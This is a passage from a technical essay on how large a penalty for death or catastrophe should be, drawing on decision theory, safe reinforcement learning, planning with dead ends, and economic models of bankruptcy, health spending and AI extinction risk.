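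This is almost a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off for certain. The buyer gets a little safety in return, though, and Gustafsson accepts that the principle his argument needs may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses. He also mentions a rule that violates continuity, satisfies the other three axioms and never leads to a sure loss. His argument is persuasive if rational agents can't have infinitely strong preferences. A person who thinks death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar will see nothing wrong with paying the fee.

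### Ignoring small probabilities

Another reply keeps lexical priority but treats small enough risks as zero. Lawyers call such a risk de minimis, meaning too small to matter. In Smith's version, the agent deletes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and then applies the lexical rule. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, the drive to the pharmacy counts as safe, so the friend gets the painkillers.

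The result depends on how the agent divides up the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. A random pill has a 1 in 1 million chance of being poisoned, which is above the threshold. But if the agent lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores all ten. If it lists every pill separately, all the outcomes fall below the threshold and it has none left to evaluate.

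Grouping outcomes that are equally bad gives the right answer here but fails if the pills differ. Suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. The outcomes are no longer equally bad, so the agent lists them separately and ignores them all. Making the poison deadlier has therefore made it permissible to hand over a pill. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. This guarantees that at least one outcome is left to evaluate, but dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

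Long sequences of choices cause a similar problem. An agent that makes 100 choices a day for 50 years, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of death, makes about 1.8 million choices and has a 17% chance of dying from one of them. If it evaluates the choices one at a time, it ignores every one of these risks. If it evaluates them as a single plan, the risk is far above the threshold, and lexical priority rules out the plan whatever its benefits. The agent could keep a running total of its risks, but it would have to remember all its past choices and foresee its future ones. An agent that assigns death a finite utility needs no running total, because the risk in each choice slightly reduces that choice's expected utility, and these reductions add up.

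Stefánsson's objection applies even to a single choice. Imagine that God offers a government a rise in national income in exchange for a negligible chance of human extinction, then offers a slightly larger rise for a slightly larger chance, and so on. With a sharp threshold, the government is willing to trade until it reaches a point where no rise in income could justify the next tiny increase in risk. With a vague threshold, each offer seems better than the one before, yet the last is plainly worse than the first. The government's choices then form a cycle, unless neither choice is permissible for some pair of neighbouring offers.

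Smith's solution is to define negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need a lot. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains one would need none, even if each pill is considered separately, so the agent can't make the risk negligible by dividing it into smaller ones.

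This measure has its own problems. The agent would still have to give full weight to one poisoned pill in a pile of a trillion, but could ignore a much more likely car crash. Repeating a risk also doesn't make it harder to ignore. By Smith's rules, "a crash on one of these drives" is as abnormal as the least abnormal of the individual crashes, so an agent that can ignore each crash can ignore them all together, even over so many drives that one of them will probably be fatal. Stefánsson adds that an earlier version of the theory also has a sharp cut-off, so a tiny difference can still determine the agent's choice.

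### Death by degrees

People who reject continuity usually still accept it for small differences, where nothing terrible is at stake. The philosopher Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that this compromise is untenable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in his proof and gave a better one.

Suppose there are five outcomes, a to e, each slightly worse than the one before, and each of the middle three is exactly as good as an even gamble between its two neighbours. Then b is as good as an even gamble between a and c. We can replace c in that gamble with its own equivalent, an even gamble between b and d, and then replace d with an even gamble between c and e. The resulting gamble is exactly as good as b and gives a one-in-eight chance of e, although its best prize, a, is only slightly better than b. The same construction works for a sequence of any length, and with enough small steps the last outcome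 can be a disaster.

Temkin's example was a series of incomes falling a dollar at a time from more than $1 million a year to nothing, but the argument also applies to lifespans. The best outcome could be fifty more years of life, the next fifty years less a day, and so on down to death today. If the agent would make some trade-off at every step, it must accept some chance of dying today to gain one extra day at the end of a long life.

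The argument assumes that a prize can be replaced with an equally good gamble, which is a form of independence that some theorists reject. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a similar result follows without it, from a slightly stronger assumption about small differences. They prefer to deny that continuity holds at every small step. As outcomes get worse, they stop being satisfactory at some point, and a person might refuse to risk crossing that line for a small gain. If the line is vague, no particular step looks like an exception, just as removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap.

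A defender of lexical priority can say the same about lifespans, but then some difference of a day, or some vague range of such differences, must have the infinite weight that death seemed to have. Stefánsson allows that the lexical rule may still be useful to policymakers when they can't estimate probabilities and utilities precisely enough for an ordinary calculation.

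## How large a finite penalty for death must be

A designer who wants a cautious agent, but doesn't want to treat death as infinitely bad, has to assign death a finite utility low enough to keep the agent away from danger. How low it must be depends on how much the agent can gain by taking a risk and how likely it is to die in the attempt.

### Gain divided by risk

Suppose living on is worth L, and the agent can collect an extra gain g now by adding a probability p of death. Accepting is worth g + (1 − p)L + pB and refusing is worth L, so the agent refuses if

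L − B > g/p

An agent will turn down a gain that adds a risk of death only if the utility of living, L, exceeds the utility of dying, B, by more than the gain divided by the added risk. If the gain is 1 and the added risk is one in a thousand, B must be more than 1,000 below L.

The agent that chose between safe, risky and exit follows this rule. Taking the risky option for one step gains it 0.5. The 10% chance of death comes a step later, so with γ at 0.9 it counts as 0.09. The gain therefore outweighs the risk only if dying loses the agent less than 0.5/0.09 = 5.56. The safe life ahead is worth 10, so the agent refuses the risky option if B, the utility of death, is below 10 − 5.56 = 4.44. This is the value at which it switched from safe to risky.

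No finite floor B rules out every risk of death, since lowering B only makes the acceptable risks smaller. A finite floor can work if there is a smallest possible risk. Suppose any choice that changes the chance of death changes it by at least one in a million, and no gain exceeds 5. Then a gap of more than 5 million between B and the utility of surviving is enough to rule out every added risk.

A process with finitely many states and actions always has a minimum of this kind, because only finitely many policies need comparing. The agent always follows a policy with the lowest possible expected discount at death, D, when B is to the left of the first corner on the graph of value against B. In any one finite problem, a low enough floor therefore produces the same choices as lexical priority for a low D, but no single floor does this in every problem.

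A designer could also calculate B from the largest risk they would personally accept for a given gain. Much of the research on penalties has the stricter goal of an agent that never takes an avoidable risk.

### Dead ends in planning

Researchers in automated planning study agents that must reach a goal at the lowest total cost, where each action has a cost and may have a random result. Their standard model assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. A crater that a rover might fall into breaks this assumption because it is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. If every policy has some chance of ending up there, and costs keep accumulating, every policy has an infinite expected cost.

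*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two remedies. The first is a finite penalty for reaching a dead end, which amounts to setting B to minus the penalty. In the paper's example, someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a cheap flight has a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so they should take the cheap flight.

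The second remedy is an infinite penalty, for cases like climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end means a climber dies. The agent again follows lexical priority. It first maximises its chance of reaching the goal, then picks, among the policies that tie, the one with the lowest expected cost on the runs that succeed.

A three-state example shows when the two remedies lead to the same choice. The agent can take a safe action, which has a cost of 3 and always reaches the goal, or a risky action, which has a cost of 1 and reaches the goal half the time and a dead end otherwise. The risky action lowers the cost by 2 but adds a 0.5 probability of reaching the dead end, so the threshold penalty is 2/0.5 = 4. At exactly 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. Above 4, it takes the safe action, as it would if the penalty were infinite.

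Kolobov and colleagues state that every such problem has a finite threshold, and that any penalty above it gives exactly the same best policies as the infinite penalty (Theorem 7). They are right that a large enough penalty makes the best policies maximize the chance of success, because it outweighs any reduction in cost. But when policies tie on that chance, the best policies under the two penalties can differ, because the finite version counts the cost of failed runs and the infinite version ignores it.

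For example, suppose route A costs 2 and succeeds half the time. Route B costs 1, succeeds 45% of the time and fails 35% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the agent gets a last attempt that costs another 7 and works one time in four. Both routes therefore succeed half the time. Route A costs 2 on average and route B costs 2.4, so the agent takes route A under any large finite penalty. On successful runs alone, route B costs only 1.7 on average, so the agent takes route B under the infinite penalty. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) describes a criterion from 2017 that removes this mismatch by also counting the cost of failed runs.

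### Giving up

A finite penalty can also make a dead end preferable to a state from which the agent can still reach the goal. Suppose the penalty is 100, and a state has only one action, which costs 1.01 and leads to the goal 1% of the time and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the penalty.

Kolobov and colleagues say that a higher penalty can't solve this problem. This holds in their example only because they define the action's cost in terms of the penalty, so the two rise together. If the action's cost stays at 1.01, a penalty of 200 gives the state an expected cost of 199.01, which is below the penalty. But for any penalty the designer picks, some other problem will contain a state with a higher expected cost.

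Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state and incur the penalty B. The agent does so once the expected cost of continuing reaches B, so no state can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. This option makes sense for the concert, because anyone can stay at home and lose the price of the ticket, but it makes less sense when the penalty stands for death, because an agent in a survivable position with a high expected cost would then choose to die.

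To find out which version is easier to solve, Kolobov and colleagues tested both on 21 problems from two planning competitions. After looking at each problem, they guessed that a penalty of 500 would be reasonable for all of them. On every problem, the resulting policy was also optimal under the infinite penalty, and finding it was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite version. The infinite version is slow because the algorithm has to find the highest possible chance of success before it can look for the most efficient way to achieve it.

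They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they think a suitable value is usually easy to guess. Their test supports this for small puzzles that a person can inspect. They could confirm that 500 was high enough because they had also solved the infinite version, which a designer using the shortcut won't have done.

### Trading cost against the chance of success

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to both kinds of penalty. They imagine a person who wants to cross a river that flows towards a deadly waterfall. Swimming is less dangerous the further upstream the person starts, and there is a bridge 10,000 metres upstream. With an infinite penalty, the person always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from a point just short of it would be almost perfectly safe.

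With a finite penalty, the person may swim, but the right penalty depends on the problem. Freire and Delgado prove that a penalty is high enough to make the agent prefer the safer of two policies if it exceeds

expected cost of the safer policy / difference in the chance of success

This is g/p with a high estimate of g, since it assumes the riskier policy might have zero cost. For the three-state example it gives 3/0.5 = 6, though any penalty above 4 is enough.

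No fixed penalty works for every problem. Suppose the penalty is 500 and a safe route costs 1,000. Another route costs 1 and fails 1% of the time, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6. The agent takes the second route, and it would even give up, at a cost of 500, rather than take the safe one.

Their own proposal, GUBS (goals with utility-based semantics), limits g instead of raising the penalty. The utility of a run is u(cost), plus a bonus K if the run reaches the goal. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays within fixed limits, say from 1 at zero cost down towards 0 at very high cost. If K is at least 1, any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't.

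The agent still makes trade-offs when it compares policies. With these limits, it will exchange a policy whose chance of success is P for one with a lower chance P′ only if

P′/P > K/(1 + K)

With K at 1, the agent never gives up certain success for a chance of success below 0.5. With K above 89, it never accepts a success rate of 0.89 in place of 0.90, even if the 0.89 option costs 1 and the 0.90 option costs 1,000. The same K gives the same guarantee in every problem, which no fixed penalty can do. No K produces lexical priority, because the agent will still accept a small enough drop in the chance of success if the saving is large enough.

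This guarantee requires a more complicated policy. Because u flattens out, an agent that has already accumulated a high cost has little reason to avoid adding to it, so its best action depends on its accumulated cost as well as its present state. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* gives the first exact method, for a u that falls exponentially, but its optimal policies need a lot of memory. In Freire and Delgado's tests on a small river, a K of 1 kept the chance of crossing above 0.96 in all three currents. In the strongest current, though, the GUBS agent was less likely to succeed than an agent with a finite penalty and the same average cost. Making u fall more slowly improved the GUBS agent's results.

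In Otsubo's more direct approach, the designer limits the probability of failure, and the agent finds the best-performing policy within that limit. Otsubo objects to penalties because it is hard to tell what failure probability a given penalty will produce.

A penalty may also fail to produce the level of risk the designer wants. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the designer's limit on risk lets the agent take a rewarding but fatal action with a probability of 0.1. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so any probability from 0 to 1 is equally good. This happens because the agent's policy changes only at the corners of the graph of value against B. Reaching an intermediate risk requires mixing policies at random, as Otsubo's best policies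 do.

### When failure comes later

A dangerous action may not kill at once. A driver going too fast may be unable to stop before hitting a pedestrian, even though the collision is still a few seconds away. A learning agent in this position continues to collect rewards until the collision, and discounting reduces the weight of the delayed penalty.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large the penalty must be when nothing happens at random. In their model, failure is an absorbing state with a reward of −C at every step, so B is −C/(1−γ). Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the failure it leads to. The best an unsafe action can offer is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −C forever:

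(r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H)/(1−γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. At worst it then gets the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, which is worth r_min/(1−γ). The agent avoids every unsafe action if the first amount is below the second. Multiplying both by 1−γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1.

| γ | H | C must exceed | B must be below |
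|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | −10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.7 | −173 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | −376,000 |

In the last row, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of only 0.000027, so the penalty has to be enormous to affect the agent's choices. If failure were immediate (H = 0), the condition would be C > −r_min, which means the per-step reward for death would only have to be lower than the worst reward in life.

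The bound on C rises further when failure is uncertain. Suppose the unsafe action leads to failure after H steps with probability p, and otherwise to the highest reward forever. In the derivation, pγ^H then replaces γ^H. With γ at 0.99 and H at 10, lowering p from 1 to 0.001 raises the bound from 0.11 to about 1,100.

Thomas and colleagues built the original bound into a learning algorithm. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to simulate ten-step runs, and sets C from the highest and lowest rewards it has seen. They tested it on four simulated robots. They removed the constant bonus that three of the standard tasks give for every step the robot stays up, because it already rewards survival. Their agents performed about as well as agents trained with several earlier safe-learning methods, and had far fewer failures.

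### A finite threshold for a single penalty

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty that the agent receives once, when it fails. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If there is a limit to how long the agent can go without failing outside this set, some finite penalty is enough to keep it inside. The agent then behaves exactly as the best safe agent would, and any larger penalty gives the same result.

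For rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and failure at most ten steps after the unsafe action, the formula from Massiani and colleagues gives a penalty of 11.6. That is 1 more than the 10.6 in the table, because they let the agent earn a last reward on the step when it fails. Their formula can also give a much lower penalty, because it uses the value of the best safe life available from the worst safe state, whereas Thomas and colleagues assume that a safe life might earn the lowest reward forever. If the value of that best safe life is above about 10.6 in this example, the agent stays safe with no penalty, because a safe life earns more than the unsafe action could.

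The limit on the time to failure excludes many smooth models of physical systems. In these models, a state just past the point of no return moves away from it so slowly that failure can take arbitrarily long, so H has no maximum and the formula gives no finite penalty. Massiani and colleagues reply that the models are unrealistic in this respect, because the long delays they predict don't match what people observe.

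### Diameter and controllability

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, base the penalty on two properties of the environment. They consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, with no discounting. The diameter is the longest average time that any policy takes to reach an ending, from any starting state. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. Their "Minmax penalty" has a size of

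(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

or the size of the lowest reward, if that is a worse penalty. The numerator limits what the agent could gain by being unsafe, and the denominator is the smallest difference in risk, so this is g/p for a whole environment. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, the diameter is 20 steps and the controllability is 0.05, the penalty is 1.1 × 20/0.05 = 440.

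Two policies that differ only in some harmless detail are equally safe, so the smallest difference in safety between policies can be 0. The formula makes sense only if it uses the smallest difference above zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also say that any penalty weaker than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe, but that claim is too strong. In the three-state example, the formula gives 6 when the range of rewards is extended to include 0 for the end states, and a smaller penalty is enough.

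Calculating either property would require knowing the outcome of every policy, so their learning algorithm uses a rough substitute for the penalty, the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. This assumes a controllability of 1, which is correct only when there is no randomness, though the estimate tends to grow as the agent encounters unsafe states. In a simulated navigation task with obstacles, the method led to far fewer collisions than three standard algorithms, two of them designed to respect safety limits. The agent also earned less reward, partly because the task rewarded it for moving towards the goal and the safe routes were less direct.

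### Newer variations

These thresholds apply to an agent that always takes the best action. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that get a bonus for varying their choices, as many current learning algorithms do. Such an agent gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. But above a finite threshold, its most likely action is always safe, and a designer can deploy a version that takes only that action. The threshold rises with the size of the bonus. It also grows exponentially with the longest delay before failure, unless the designer can apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable.

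Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, found a case in which a small penalty is enough. Their agents must reach a goal without violating a constraint, such as a ban on collisions, in a task with no randomness or discounting. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or violates the constraint. The penalty only has to exceed the reward for reaching the goal, so that an agent that does both on the same step ends up below zero. They also scale down the running costs so that even the successful run with the highest costs ends above zero. Like GUBS, this method limits how much an agent can gain by failing early to avoid further costs. To find the right scale, the designer first has to solve simpler versions of the task.

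*The Weakest Link* (2026) applies a penalty of −n, with n growing without limit, to the training of reasoning language models. If at least one policy has a finite return in the limit, the best policy has no chance of entering the penalised region. If every policy has some chance of entering it, all of them are worth minus infinity, and the agent faces the same tie as the doctor with three risky medicines.

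Another method avoids choosing a penalty. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) trains a robot to catch and steady tumbling objects. Whenever the robot breaks a constraint, it loses all its later rewards with a probability that depends on how serious the violation is. The designer sets only the maximum probability for each constraint. But losing the later rewards amounts to setting B to zero, so it deters violations only if those rewards are worth more than zero.

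### What an oversized floor costs

Setting the floor B far below the threshold does no harm only if the agent knows the exact probabilities and has finished learning. Such an agent makes the same choices for every value of B below the threshold.

Suppose B is −10^9 and the agent's estimate of the chance of death is wrong by 10^−8. The error changes the expected value of an option by 10, which is the value of an entire safe life in the example with safe, risky and exit. If two routes are equally dangerous, but the agent overestimates the danger of the shorter one by 10^−8, it will take the longer route even if that route yields 9 fewer units of reward.

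Experience can't provide estimates this precise. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 10^−8, an agent would need about 300 million trials without a death. Having many options makes the problem worse, because the agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, and it is likely to have underestimated that option's danger.

Ordinary rewards also lose most of their influence when the estimates are correct. With the same floor, the agent will give up 9 units of reward to reduce its chance of death by 10^−8. If every option carries a slightly different risk, the agent behaves much like one that gives lexical priority to survival.

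Large penalties can also cause rounding errors. In the single-precision format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers near −10^9 are 64 apart. If the estimated value of a very dangerous state is close to −10^9, adding a reward of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Even moderate penalties can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to −5 in a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The smallest penalties led to unsafe policies, and the largest made training take longer. Massiani and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, although it leaves the best policy unchanged. They expect the smallest penalty that is large enough to work best in practice.

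An agent that learns mainly from penalties may end up doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises particular actions rather than death, calls this the "inaction trap". In its experiments, every training run with a penalty and no reward for success ended with a success rate of zero. A finite penalty for death doesn't remove the reward for success, but a very large one can make that reward negligible by comparison.

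One way to avoid setting a larger penalty than necessary is to start with a small one and raise it during training until the agent is safe enough. Optimisation methods have long adjusted penalties this way, and the learning algorithm in *ROSARL* does something similar. The drawback is that the agent has to fail repeatedly to show that the penalty is still too small. Those failures do little harm in a simulation, but a physical robot may not survive the first one.

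## Bankruptcy, mortality and catastrophe in economic models

Economists need to be able to defend the value they assign to death, because they use their models to recommend how much to spend on medicine or on preventing disasters. Where they can, they infer this value from the risks that people accept for money. The designer of a cautious robot, by contrast, can pick any penalty for death that makes the robot cautious enough.

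### An investor who can go broke

Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton published the first models of how to consume and invest over time in 1969. According to *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Bankruptcy*, a collection of papers by Suresh Sethi and his co-authors, neither model allowed for bankruptcy. *Explicit Solution of a General Consumption/Investment Problem* (Karatzas, Lehoczky and colleagues, 1986) added bankruptcy to the problem. The investor divides wealth between a safe asset and risky ones and decides how much to consume. If the wealth runs out, the investor receives a fixed payoff P and the problem ends. P is the same quantity as the baseline B, and it might represent life on welfare or help from relatives.

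The investor's behaviour depends on how P compares with the value of consuming nothing forever and the value of consuming without limit. If consuming c gives utility U(c) per year and the investor discounts the future at rate ρ per year, these values are U(0)/ρ and U(∞)/ρ. When P is below U(0)/ρ, ruin is never worth choosing, because anyone with a little money left can put it in the safe asset and live on the interest. When P is above U(∞)/ρ, the investor wants to be ruined as soon as possible. Between the two values, ruin is one of the investor's options, and it appeals more to poorer investors.

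Suppose that utility is the logarithm of consumption, that the interest and discount rates are both 4%, and that there are no risky assets. An investor with wealth x who spends c a year until the money runs out gets

P + x·(U(c) − ρP)/c

Here ρP is the break-even reward, so the investor chooses the c that gives the most utility above break-even per dollar spent. With logarithmic utility, this c is 2.72 times the constant consumption equivalent to P. If ruin is as good as consuming $10,000 a year forever, anyone with less than about $680,000 spends $27,200 a year until the money is gone, which takes 33 years for someone who starts with $500,000. Anyone with more lives on the interest and never goes broke.

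Now add stocks that return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset on average, with a volatility of 20% a year. The problem still has an exact solution:

x = 25c·(1 − (c₀/c)^1.74)

where c₀, the rate of consumption just before ruin, is 70% of the consumption that P is equivalent to. The chance of eventual ruin is c₀/c. The table applies this to an investor with $500,000, who can borrow to buy stocks.

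| Ruin is as good as consuming | Consumption per year | Stocks held | Chance of eventual ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, forever | $20,000 | $625,000 | 0% |
| $10,000 a year, forever | $22,900 | $783,000 | 31% |
| $20,000 a year, forever | $28,300 | $1,077,000 | 49% |

A higher P makes the investor spend more and take more risk, because the payoff makes the worst outcome less bad. The first row is Merton's solution, in which ruin is infinitely bad because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That solution is incorrect for any finite P. The same collection reports that Karatzas and his co-authors found Merton's solution right under some conditions and wrong under others.

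A bad enough prospect can also make a cautious person gamble. *Optimal Consumption and Investment Policies Allowing Consumption Constraints and Bankruptcy* (Lehoczky, Sethi and Shreve, 1983) studies an investor who may have to consume at least some minimum, and whose risky asset returns no more on average than the safe one. This investor is risk-averse about consumption but can still be risk-seeking about wealth.

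For example, suppose someone needs the interest on $1 million to get by, interest is 4% and the discount rate is 2%. Getting by forever has a utility of 100, and ruin has a utility of 0. If this person has $500,000 and spends only the minimum, the money lasts 17 years and the plan is worth 29. Staking everything on a fair double-or-nothing coin toss is worth 50. Lowering the utility of ruin to −100 raises the coin toss's advantage from 21 to 41. This follows the general rule that a lower utility of ruin favours the policy with the lower expected discount factor at ruin. Without the bet, ruin is certain in 17 years. The bet risks immediate ruin, but its even chance of avoiding ruin forever outweighs the possible loss of those 17 years.

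Some later work limits the risk directly, as Otsubo did for planners. *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint on the Probability of Lifetime Ruin* (2012) builds on the results of Karatzas and his co-authors to find the best policy that keeps the chance of going broke before death below a chosen level.

### Why economists add a constant to the utility of living

Most economic models assume that extra consumption matters less as people get richer. The usual utility function is c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption and η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls. When η is 1, the function is log c instead. A common choice is η = 2, which gives −1/c.

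That function is negative however much a person consumes. In most applications this doesn't matter, because everyone in the model lives equally long and only differences in utility affect choices. But if death counts as zero and length of life can vary, each extra year lowers total utility. Even the richest person in the model would then maximize utility by dying immediately, as would an AIXI-style agent with negative rewards.

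Many economists avoided this by keeping η below 1, which makes utility positive. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, kept the more realistic values of η and added a constant b instead. With η at 2, utility becomes

u(c) = b − 1/c

The utility of death stays at zero, so adding b to the utility of being alive has the same effect on choices as lowering the utility of death. Life is now worth continuing whenever consumption is above 1/b.

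To turn this into money, we divide the utility of a year by the utility of an extra dollar, which is 1/c². A year of life is then worth

(b − 1/c)·c² = bc² − c

Economists can use this formula to estimate b from people's behaviour. They start from the value of a statistical life, the total that a large group would pay to prevent one death among its members. If 1,000 people would each pay $2,000 to reduce their own risk of death by one in a thousand, that value is $2 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. If we measure consumption in units of that average, b − 1 = 6, so b = 7.

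The break-even level of consumption is then a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This level depends heavily on η. Fitting the constant to the same data gives about $100 with logarithmic utility and $11,100 with η at 3. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and nothing suggests that they would rather be dead. I would therefore not trust the formula far below the incomes it was fitted to.

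Hall and Jones mention another anomaly, which the economist Sherwin Rosen had pointed out. Near the break-even level, a person who prefers life to death may still accept a gamble that could kill them. Someone who consumes $8,000 a year has a utility of 7 − 5 = 2, and doubling that consumption to $16,000 raises it to 4.5. Since death has a utility of zero, an even chance of the higher income or immediate death has an expected utility of 2.25, so the person takes the gamble.

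### Health spending

As income rises, the constant makes survival worth more relative to consumption, because an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, while buying a third car adds little. When consumption doubles from the American average, −1/c rises only from −1 to −0.5, but the value of a year of life in the formula rises from 6 units to 26.

Hall and Jones used this to ask how much the United States should spend on health. In the simplest version of their model, a planner divides income between consumption and medicine to maximise life expectancy multiplied by utility per year. The full version adds income growth and a separate death rate for each age group. They set η at 2, based on studies of saving, asset prices and labour supply. They chose b so that the life of someone in their late thirties was worth $3 million in 2000, which gave a b of 26 in their units. The $3 million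 figure is near the low end of the published estimates they cite, which ran from about $2 million to $9 million.

Health's share of spending had risen from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In most of the simulations, the best share exceeds 30% by 2050, with a range of 23% to 45%. The curvature of utility, η, mostly determines how fast the best share rises, though the share falls slightly over time when utility is close to logarithmic. The constant, b, mostly determines the level of the best share. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $3 million raises b to 42.7 and the best share for 2000 to 28%, almost double the share Americans actually spent.

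The model predicts that the value of a statistical life will grow faster than income, and Hall and Jones cite two studies in which it grew about twice as fast. The evidence on individuals fits the model less well. Within the United States, health spending rises less than proportionally with a person's income, but this is hard to interpret because insurance limits what people can choose.

### How much extinction risk to accept for growth

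Jones applied the same utility function to advanced AI, which could make everyone richer or kill everyone. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction, which has a utility of zero. Another year of AI use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (10%/1%). A year of life is now worth 6 times a year's consumption, so society should use the AI until rising incomes raise that ratio to 10, and then stop.

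| η | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises so slowly that society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio at which society should stop using the AI drops from 10 to 5. The ratio is already above 5, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever η is. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

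His second model has a single decision, and all the risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The next table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each of four possible benefits.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
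| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The acceptable risk for the third benefit, infinite consumption, depends heavily on whether utility has an upper limit. With η at 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption raises it by only a sixth. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level forever. Ordinary growth would have closed part of the gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If a year of life were worth 12 times consumption instead of 6, the limit would be 3.8%. With logarithmic utility or any η below 1, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

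Longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do, because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and under low discounting this gain can dominate the calculation. When Jones gives the future much more weight, with η at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, while the acceptable risk for infinite consumption combined with halved mortality rises from 30% to 91%.

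In that calculation lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever, but Jones shows that the effect doesn't depend on this. If births stay constant and life expectancy doubles, the population eventually doubles too, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the tables suggest.

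The model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. An online post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include this option. After correcting a coding error in 2025, its author reported that a pause is best for some parameter values. In an earlier model of growth and safety, Jones found that safety eventually takes priority over growth under many standard utility functions, including the logarithm. The best growth rate can then be well below the feasible rate, and sometimes falls to zero.

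In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine how extinction risk affects the incentive to prevent extinction. In their model, a family of constant size replaces its dead with children, so individual deaths give it no reason to discount the future. Extinction can't be offset this way, so if its probability is M each year, the family discounts the future at a rate of M. A higher risk therefore reduces the value of the future that prevention would protect. With constant utility per year, surviving this year is worth about 1,000 years of utility if M is 0.1%, but about 100 if M is 1%.

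They assign no value to anything after extinction, but giving extinction a very negative value would not remove the paradox. As with any constant background risk of death, the value assigned to extinction cancels out of every comparison unless people can end the risk for good or have another reason to discount the future.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists can observe what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, but they have no comparable data for the end of civilisation. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the value assigned to that outcome could determine the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

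His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Future consumption is C times today's, and Y is the logarithm of C. He asks how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit in the future. The answer depends on the average value of C^(−η). If Y has a normal distribution with a known spread, very large falls in consumption are so rare that this average is finite.

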